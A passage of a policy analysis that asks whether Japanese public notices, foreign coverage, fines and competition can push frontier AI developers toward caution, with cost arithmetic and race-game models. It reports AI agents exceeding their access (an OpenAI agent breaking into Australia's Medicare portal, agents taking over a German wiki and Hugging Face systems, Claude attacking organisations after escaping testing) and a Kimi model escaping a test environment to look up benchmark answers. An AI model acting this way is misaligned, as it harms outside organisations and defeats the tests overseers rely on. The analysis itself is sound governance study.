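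Some useful changes are inexpensive and have effects worldwide. A developer can publish a safety assessment it had promised, or explain how it tested a model, without postponing any sales, and people outside Japan can read the document too. If it costs $1 million in staff time, the arithmetic is the same as for the filter, and Japanese sales alone could justify it. But a developer might prefer the notice if the assessment contains something embarrassing.

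Engineers also have to recheck each national version when the underlying model changes, so a company that received similar requests from several countries might find it cheaper to change the product for everyone. Japan would then get a worldwide change that its own market was too small to justify.

Local offices offer another way to influence the main product. The head of OpenAI's Korean office said that feedback from Korean users had helped develop the company's image and voice models and its flagship model, Astra, according to 안. A Tokyo office could likewise pass on complaints from Japanese customers. Headquarters has reason to listen to suggestions that would increase sales. A request to delay a model for more testing offers no such benefit, and local staff whose job is to sell the model may not press for it very hard.

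## Whether news coverage abroad makes a Japanese notice more costly

In the worked example, Japanese sales alone didn't justify the two-week delay. A notice would also have to cost the invented developer $285 million elsewhere, or about 0.6% of one year's $48 billion in sales outside Japan. If the developer put the chance of a notice at one in ten instead of one half, the figure would be about 3.8%. A small reaction abroad could therefore matter more than a large one in Japan.

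A Japanese notice could lead foreign customers to cancel contracts and foreign regulators to open inquiries that end in fines. Investors might sell shares, and staff might leave. But all of them would first have to hear of the notice and decide that it concerns them. The closest comparison is Australia, another mid-sized market, whose prime minister publicly criticised OpenAI in September 2026.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

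In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's products, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

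OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI reported it to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, revealed the breach at the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 23 September. He also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the slow disclosure had disappointed him, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

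By 24 September, Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) had reported the breach in Britain, and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) had reported it in the trade press. In the United States, ABC News ran an Associated Press report, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). On 29 September, Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) carried the company's apology in China, and Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, covered it in South Africa. Kobie and Coker write for publications aimed at people who buy and protect their employers' software, so the news probably reached some of the customers whose opinion matters most to OpenAI.

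Albanese had no fine he could threaten when he spoke. It was still unclear in November whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk.

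OpenAI was more selective about who would answer questions. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and that the Senate eventually cancelled the hearing. Both companies then appeared before a joint parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

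Kwon apologised again and described several changes. The table lists them with the earlier steps.

| Change | Reported | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| New framework for reporting incidents | 5 September | Worldwide |
| Taskforce on AI cyber risk | 29 September | Australia |
| Immediate notice to those affected by a breach | 6 October | Worldwide |
| Review of agent tests back to November 2025 | 6 October | Worldwide |
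| More monitoring while new models train | 6 October | Worldwide |
| "Immediate intervention" when agents prove capable of unauthorised actions | 6 October | Worldwide |

Most of these changes reach well beyond Australia, which is more than would be expected from a mid-sized market. This is probably because the agent broke into the portal while OpenAI was training and evaluating a model, so a filter for Australian users would not have fixed the problem. But Australia could press for changes only because OpenAI had reported the breach.

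None of the changes in the table delays a model or removes a profitable ability. Extra monitoring and reviewing almost a year of tests take staff and computing time, but OpenAI could do both while continuing to sell its products. The case supports something between the weak and strong forms of the claim, because the changes were worldwide but fairly cheap. The evidence that OpenAI has made them is largely Kwon's word.

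### How much of this was Australia's doing

OpenAI had begun to change its reporting before Albanese said anything. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the review that followed found the Medicare breach. Then Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company admitted this on 5 September and said that such incidents called for more transparency. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), from the same day, reports that OpenAI promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks.

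OpenAI emailed Services Australia five days after that, although it had known of the breach for about a month. The press coverage may have prompted the email, or the company may have finished checking the facts. Either way, a news report without government backing was enough to get an admission and a promise of better disclosure.

Albanese's criticism probably did more to shape the later steps. OpenAI's promise to notify people immediately addresses his main complaint, and the company is very unlikely to have set up an Australian taskforce without pressure from Australia. But it might well have extended its review and monitoring after Hugging Face anyway.

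Australia also had leverage besides publicity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that AI companies want to build data centres there because it has land and renewable energy. An earlier Straits Times article, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), reported that the breach had brought closer scrutiny of data centre approvals and that new AI laws were due from 2027. OpenAI therefore had reasons to placate the Australian government that were unrelated to news coverage abroad. Japan's AI Promotion Act, by contrast, gives officials no permit to withhold.

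### Whether anyone abroad would hear of a notice

The Medicare story had almost all the features that attract foreign news coverage. A prime minister told it at the United Nations, the victim was a trusted public institution, and OpenAI had taken nearly three months to report what was described as the first breach of its kind. A statement from Japan's Cabinet Office that a developer hadn't answered a questionnaire would have none of these features and might well go unreported outside Japan.

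Foreign news agencies reported the Cabinet Office's criticism of Grok, so a Japanese statement can get coverage abroad. But fake sexual images attract coverage more easily than a missing safety assessment does, so foreign newspapers may ignore the notices that concern frontier safety most directly.

Officials could make foreign coverage more likely with little effort by publishing the notice in English on the same day, having a minister announce it, and including evidence that a reporter in London or New York could check. A vague notice in Japanese gives foreign reporters little to report, and a developer can more easily dismiss it as a misunderstanding.

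A developer can also publish its own account first. The released messages show that government staff in Canberra worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready. A developer that receives private guidance in Japan could likewise announce a modest fix before the notice appears, and foreign reporters would then be reporting on a problem the company had already dealt with.

Even after a notice, a company can limit the damage by apologising. Xinhua reported that within a week of the UN speech, Albanese told reporters OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach came to light. A foreign customer who read that might reasonably have stopped worrying. An apology costs far less than delaying a model, and if it reduces the loss abroad enough, the developer has no financial reason to delay.

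### Customers and staff outside Japan

Foreign customers who hear of a notice must still decide whether it applies to them. A German bank has little reason to care that a chatbot gave bad advice about Japanese medicines, but it has more reason to care if officials find that an agent ignored its instructions, because the bank may be using the same agent.

Rivals can help spread the criticism. At the Sydney hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any within days. Pearlman took this as a dig at OpenAI. Anthropic's sales staff could make the same point to customers anywhere, and a prime minister's complaint would make it more convincing.

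There is little sign that customers left, since OpenAI's sales were still running at about $50 billion a year two months after Albanese's speech.

That isn't conclusive, because a 0.6% fall in a year's foreign sales would be as hard to detect as a small fall in Japan. But managers are unlikely to change a release date to avoid a loss they can't detect.

Staff are a less certain source of pressure. AI researchers can find work elsewhere, and some care a great deal about safety, so an official finding that their employer ignored a danger might lead a few to leave or to argue for change from inside. The Australian case offers no clear evidence of either, but it suggests that outside criticism can change who handles a problem. Kwon told the committee that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had written to technical contacts. After Albanese spoke, one of the company's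 most senior executives flew to Sydney to deal with it.

### Investors

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so bad news about the company can now affect its share price. OpenAI may follow. An expert comment published in July by Scimex, a science news service, described OpenAI as preparing for a possible trillion-dollar listing. The possible listing may be another reason OpenAI was so apologetic in Australia.

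For a company worth $1 trillion, a lasting 0.03% fall in the share price costs shareholders about $300 million, slightly more than the $285 million missing from the worked example. Much of that loss may already be in the calculation. If the price falls because investors expect the company to lose Japanese sales, counting both the lost sales and the fall counts the same loss twice. The fall adds a further loss only if investors take the notice as evidence of a wider problem, such as careless management or stricter regulation to come.

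The share price might also fall if the company did what Japan asked. Delaying a model reduces revenue, and shareholders who worry about a notice presumably worry about lost revenue too.

People who bought Anthropic's shares after it filed its prospectus had already accepted many other dangers, so they are unlikely to sell if the Cabinet Office finds a safety assessment incomplete. The company filed the prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American securities regulator on 26 October. Its section on risk runs to 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The warnings cover the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic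 or existential risks to humanity".

Such warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers fear. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one, and Mowshowitz considers most filings of this kind repetitive boilerplate. Anthropic's lawyers thought to include reputation among the risks, but that doesn't show the company would give up much to protect its reputation.

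A listed company in the United States must disclose information that a reasonable investor would think important. Losing 5% of its Japanese sales would cost Anthropic an estimated $125 million, less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. If a notice put only that much at risk, the company would probably not need to disclose it separately, though it might add a sentence to its next list of risks. A notice about a fault in every copy of Claude would be more likely to require disclosure.

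Shareholders who objected would struggle to force a change. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. The company also had $131 billion on hand when it filed, so a lower share price wouldn't leave it short of money soon. It may be more vulnerable later, because it has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. If it has to raise that money from investors, their opinion of its reputation will affect how much it pays for the funding.

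### Regulators that can impose fines

Developers face constant criticism, most of which has no consequences. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades them in its regular AI Safety Index, and a company can carry on despite a poor grade. An official notice might have more effect, because a regulator in another country could treat it as a reason to open its own inquiry.

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of yearly sales, which is $1.5 billion for the company in the worked example. If a Japanese notice raised the chance of the maximum fine by 19 percentage points, the expected fine would rise by $285 million, enough to cover the whole shortfall. If the fine were smaller, the chance would have to rise by more.

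A Japanese notice can prompt a foreign regulator to act only if the conduct falls under that regulator's law and the notice gives it a reason to act that it didn't already have. The European Commission's current interest in OpenAI and Anthropic is a useful test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. Publicly, the Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies.

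The questions the Commission sent in October were about breaches that the companies had disclosed themselves. OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had said that Claude got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission wanted more detail and asked whether any organisation based in the EU had been affected. Albanese had spoken in September, but the reports don't mention Australia's complaint as a reason for the questions, so the dates are weak evidence that one government's criticism sets off another's inquiry.

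The Commission read what the companies had published and used its own powers to ask for more, evidently without needing another government's finding to prompt it. A Japanese notice based on the same public material would have given it no new information. Japanese officials can't demand a developer's test results, so they will seldom have evidence that the Commission lacks.

A Japanese notice could give European regulators new information if the victim were Japanese. Suppose an agent broke into a hospital in Osaka and the hospital told the Cabinet Office. European regulators might first learn of the break-in from the Cabinet Office's notice, and could then ask whether the same agent had been active in Europe. The notice would be more useful to them if it described how the agent got in and which model it was running than if it said only that the company had handled the incident badly.

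Even then, the foreign regulator's law might not cover the conduct. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the Act does not apply, a notice about a laboratory accident would carry little threat of a European fine. The threat would be more credible if the notice concerned a product on sale in Europe.

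Governments can also respond to an incident with new laws. On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report incidents. Its standards would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. The government had already been planning AI legislation, but the breach strengthened its case and gave it a specific failing to address.

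Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements. A developer that says it wants such rules may not see them as much of a punishment.

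## Whether competition between developers outweighs public criticism

The two-week delay in the worked example costs the developer $192 million, plus whatever it loses from customers who switch to a rival for good. How many switch depends on what the rival does, and the rival's choice depends on what it expects the first developer to do. A game with two firms makes this easier to see.

### A game with two developers

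Firms A and B are equally capable, and each decides whether to develop its next model cautiously or fast. The payoffs are invented, and a higher number is better for the firm.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Firm A does better by going fast whatever B does. If B is cautious, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B is fast, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were cautious.

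If criticism reduces any fast firm's payoff by r, going fast alone yields 4 − r, and going fast alongside the other firm yields 2 − r. Caution is the better choice against a cautious rival if 3 > 4 − r, and against a fast rival if 1 > 2 − r. Both conditions simplify to r > 1. If r is 1.5, for example, both firms choose caution and get 3 each, which is more than the 2 each they would get without criticism.

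The result is very different if the criticism hurts only A. Going fast alongside B would now give A only 0.5, so A slows down and gets 1. B keeps going fast and gets 4. Compared with no criticism, A has lost 1 and B has gained 2, which B can spend on chips and researchers for its next model. Criticism that hurts firms unevenly can therefore shift the advantage to the firm that cares least about its reputation.

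The Japanese government's notices could easily affect developers unevenly. Each notice names one company, and some companies have much more to lose in Japan than others. A developer that lets anyone download its model has less revenue at risk there than OpenAI, because people who already have the file can keep using it whatever the government publishes.

The game treats the choice as a single event, but developers bring out new models every few months. Each could stay cautious for as long as the other does. A firm that broke this pattern would get 4 once and then 2 in every later round, because its rival would speed up too. If a firm values each round at δ times the one before, staying cautious pays when

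3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2, so reasonably patient firms could restrain themselves without any criticism. But each firm would need to see whether the other was being careful, and to believe that it could catch up after falling behind once. An outside body that could check both firms would help a lot with the first requirement, but Japanese officials can't make such checks under Article 16.

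### Where the race argument comes from

The best-known version of this argument is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

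In this model, if every team knows how capable the others are, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, which measures how much the teams mind losing, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams minded losing half as much, e would be 0.5 and the leader would choose 0.4.

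Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity (e) set at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, and 67% if both teams know both. Today's developers are closer to the second case, because anyone can look up how their released models rank.

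The model leaves out customers, regulators and reputations, so it can't show that public criticism is too weak to matter. It also ends when somebody builds the first powerful AI, and it assumes that safety slows developers down. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later model, also assumes that safe developers move more slowly and pay an extra cost. This assumption fits a developer that postpones a release for more tests, but it fits poorly when a developer repairs an agent that ignores its instructions, because the repair also improves the product.

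Race models contain one good argument for reputational enforcement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues hurts every firm equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that firms may then race however large the catastrophe would be.

In the two-firm game, suppose that the risk of disaster gives both firms an expected loss of D whenever at least one of them goes fast. If A expects B to go fast, A gets 1 − D by being cautious and 2 − D by going fast. Going fast is better by 1 however large D is, because A can't avoid the danger by slowing down alone. It can avoid a public notice that way, so a modest penalty for a firm's own conduct may change a decision that a far larger shared danger doesn't.

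But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters, so if a notice persuades developer A to slow down and developer B wins the race, A's extra care prevents no harm.

### How close the leaders are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and raised the record to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it by 17 November (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), so Anthropic's clear lead lasted about a week.

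A single score hides differences that matter to buyers. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of professional tasks, but judged it bad at software engineering and Fable 5.2 expensive. A company that buys Claude for programming won't necessarily leave because OpenAI is ahead in mathematics. This gives each developer a little protection in its strongest field, unless it delays long enough for a rival to catch up there.

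Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Chinese developers are further behind, but he estimates that their models rarely trail by more than 6 to 12 months. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, about 6 or 7 months behind the best closed ones.

These gaps suggest that the American developers could all slow down by several weeks and still be ahead of everyone else. A developer that slowed down alone would risk falling behind the other American developers. Complying with a Japanese request would therefore be less risky for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google if all three received it on the same day and each believed the others would comply.

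### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take competition into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The revision allowed the company to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such change and would first check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may have changed the clause since.

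There is a reasonable case for a clause like this. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, one company's refusal to offer it protects fewer people, and the company still loses sales. But the clause also weakens a notice about poor safeguards, because the developer can answer that it followed its published policy and that a rival moved first. Officials would then have to criticise the policy itself or name the rival as well. The promised public acknowledgement would help them, because they would learn from it when the company had lowered its standard and why.

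### Anthropic's delayed training run

Developers sometimes hold back when their rivals haven't. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes CEO Amodei's explanation. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

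If the finished model comes out six weeks late, and if a delay costs 10% of revenue as in the worked example, Anthropic will lose about $780 million. That is roughly six times the estimated $125 million that a Japanese notice would cost it in Japan. So at least one frontier developer was apparently willing to bear a larger cost than Japan could impose through its own market, even though OpenAI had just caught up with it that month. This is evidence against the view that competition always outweighs other pressures.

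One possible explanation is that the six-week delay set Anthropic back less than it seems to have. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and with it much of the progress toward dangerous capabilities.

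Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Both descriptions could be right, since launching late can lose a company sales without slowing its research much.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to do more than the training delay if the company keeps it up while AI increasingly automates AI research. In that case, Lifland estimates, the wait would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. An official in Tokyo who wanted publicity would ask for a postponed training run, but the waiting period might improve safety more, even though few newspapers would report it.

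Outsiders also can't confirm whether the pause is real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of the work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim. Neither had evidence, and the Japanese government would have similar trouble verifying a delay that a developer promised it.

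The reasons Amodei gives for the delay don't include criticism from any government, but reputation does play a part in the wider plan. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the principles it wants in legislation. It also describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push its rivals to copy them. Anthropic was hoping for credit, and a Japanese notice threatens blame instead, but a company that wants to be known for its caution should mind blame more than most. The case is therefore mildly encouraging for Japan, but only for companies of that kind.

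The game can include managers who value caution for its own sake. Suppose A's managers value it at 0.8. Criticism then has to reduce A's payoff by only a little more than 0.2 to make A slow down. If B's managers don't value caution at all, criticism has to reduce B's payoff by more than 1. The same notice could be enough to slow the firm that already leans towards caution but much too weak to slow the firm that officials worry about most.

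### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot made a different kind of sacrifice by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model for anyone to download. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company removed security material at two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

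Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed and put it behind the open model from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, which solved 85.7%. But the released version was still a far better hacking tool than the previous Kimi model, which had solved only 33.3%.

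Moonshot seems to have given up little that its customers pay for, since the ability it cut is one that most buyers of a coding assistant don't need. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot needed that coding skill to compete with Z.ai and DeepSeek, which *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports had been gaining on it in the rankings.

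Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company also argued that its model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Like OpenAI's clause, this ties the limit to what other companies have done. As closed models improve, Moonshot can release a stronger hacking tool each time and still meet its stated aim.

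Moonshot didn't mention its reputation, but it had reasons to worry about it. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August the previous Kimi model drew scrutiny after it got out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot was also planning to list its shares. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before the launch, but Moonshot must have filtered its data before then, so the proposal can explain the decision only if the company expected it. Concern about its reputation in Washington and Beijing, or among investors, could plausibly have contributed. But those governments and investors can also restrict its chips, exports or funding, so the case is weak evidence of how criticism would affect a developer if the critics had no such power.

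### Which customers pay for trust

A common reply to the race argument is that trust helps a company compete, so caution needn't put it at a disadvantage. Amodei offers some evidence from recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired came because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

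This claim comes from a chief executive whose strategy depends on its being true, and who gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some applicants mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages the others to race harder. Still, AI researchers are scarce, and a rival that copies a safety practice to hire them has changed its conduct, whatever the applicants really thought.

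OpenAI evidently believes that trust also attracts customers. Its *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as both the most intelligent in the world and the one most in line with human values, and tells users they can hand tasks to it with more confidence. The company also based a new test of the model's restraint on the embarrassing break-in at Hugging Face, and made the incident part of its sales pitch.

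The customers most likely to pay for careful development are companies that let agents work inside their own systems. A bank whose agent exceeds its instructions could lose its own records or leak its clients' data, so it has good reason to prefer a careful developer. A student who uses a chatbot for essays has much less at stake. Both the bank's interests and a Japanese notice would push the developer to avoid faults such as disobedient agents, leaked data or broken promises about privacy.

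Customers' trust restrains developers much less when a model harms somebody else. A car maker gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to help criminals attack a hospital, and a firm that tests software for weaknesses may prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Developers can partly solve this problem by choosing their customers. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected partners. This limits misuse without giving up buyers who want fewer restrictions.

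Customers have even less reason to reward a delay, because they get the new model later and most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy it. Some recruits may care about those people, but most buyers won't. So trust helps least with the costly decisions that the strong form of the claim covers.

Customers who do care about safety may also reward the wrong company. Suppose that A and B are both fast, and that customers respond to a notice about A by moving business worth 0.5 to B. A now gets 1.5 and B gets 2.5. A still has no reason to slow down, because caution would give it only 1, and B has gained even though it behaved no better than A. Officials could avoid this by assessing every leading developer on the same point and publishing the results together, so that a worried bank in Tokyo could tell a more careful company from one that the government hadn't assessed.

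## What happens when a developer ignores guidance

A developer that ignores guidance under the AI Promotion Act risks only a public notice. In the rule p × (J + A + F) > C, F is the expected cost of later legal action, so it is zero under the Act alone. A legal threat has to come from another law or from a change to the Act.

### Why persuasion works better with a penalty behind it

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of how mild and harsh measures fit together. It arranges a regulator's measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid only while the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once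 the company cooperates.

Persuasion takes few resources, and it suits companies whose managers want to obey the law and may turn hostile if a regulator treats them as criminals from the start. But companies that comply only when it is profitable will take advantage of a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. With an enforcement pyramid, officials start with persuasion and learn from a company's response which kind it is.

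The most severe measures have most of their effect without being used. A company that expects to lose its licence eventually if it refuses to comply has good reason to settle at the first meeting. Intermediate measures matter too, because if a regulator's only penalty were to close the company, nobody would believe it would do so over a missing document.

A fine could change the developer's decision in the worked example, where it would lose $100 million in Japan after a notice and a two-week delay would cost it $192 million. Suppose it would lose nothing abroad, the chance of a notice is one half, and a company that defies a notice has a one-in-four chance of a $1.5 billion fine. The expected fine, F, is then $375 million, and the expected cost of defiance is half of $475 million, or about $238 million. The developer would agree to the delay when officials asked in private, and they might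 never have to publish anything. Without the fine, the expected cost of defiance is only $50 million, so the developer would refuse.

Japan's current law has only one escalation step, from private guidance to a public notice. A developer willing to accept the notice faces no further sanction under the Act.

### Whether older laws already supply the threat

Defenders of the 2025 law can reply that it was not meant to work alone. In its outline of the Act, the Cabinet Office presents it as an addition to the Penal Code and industry-specific laws. On this view, officials guide a company under Article 16 and leave punishment to the older laws. This works only if those laws cover what makes a frontier model dangerous.

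Data protection law has the most complete series of escalating enforcement steps. The Personal Information Protection Commission can issue a recommendation and then an order. But Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026) reports that a business that stopped its violations at that point could keep the profits. In July 2026 the Diet passed an amendment that makes violators pay an amount equal to their unlawful profits. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reports that the payment applies only to serious cases affecting more than 1,000 people, and that the amendment takes effect within two years of promulgation.

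The same amendment loosens the rules on training. Developers will be able to collect sensitive information that is already public, such as medical histories and criminal records, without the person's consent. The Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) lists the conditions in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②*. A company must publish its name and describe what it is developing, use the data for nothing else, stop anyone from restoring the original records, and delete what it no longer needs.

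The commission could probably act against a developer whose chatbot reveals patients' records, and perhaps against one whose agent steals them. It has no authority over a model that explains how to make a pathogen, because the explanation contains no personal data.

Copyright law is less relevant. Since 2019 it has allowed developers to copy works for machine learning unless this unreasonably harms the owner's interests. In August 2026 the government drafted a code asking AI businesses to disclose their training data and how they collected it. It also asks them to tell rights holders who allege infringement whether particular web pages are in the data. Companies may withhold sensitive information, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026). The code applies to foreign companies too, but the Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, complained in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き*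 (2026) that the code has no legal force or penalties.

Copyright claims can hurt a developer. In the United States, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. But training a model on purchased books instead of pirated ones doesn't make it less capable of helping a hacker.

Criminal law applies much more easily to the person who uses a model for an attack than to the company that built it. In 2011 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Isamu Kaneko, who wrote the file-sharing program Winny, on a charge of helping users infringe copyright. The judges accepted that infringement with the program was likely to be widespread, but they weren't satisfied that Kaneko had known and accepted this. A developer that bans criminal use and filters requests would have at least as good a defence. Prosecutors also couldn't charge a developer with aiding a crime until the crime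 had taken place, so they can't use this law to make anyone test a model before releasing it.

### The threat of a new law

Supplementary Article 2 of the AI Promotion Act directs the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any necessary measures. Those measures could cover testing, release or any other aspect of a model's safety.

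Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries. The state starts by letting companies regulate themselves and moves towards detailed rules and punishment if they do it badly. The review clause fits this model, but a threat against an industry gives each company only a weak reason to behave.

Suppose a new law would cost each of five developers $100 million, and one developer makes the law 10 percentage points more likely by ignoring guidance. That developer's expected loss is $10 million, while its four rivals' combined expected loss is $40 million. It has no financial reason to consider its rivals' losses. Anthropic, which supports binding rules, might not regard the new law as a loss.

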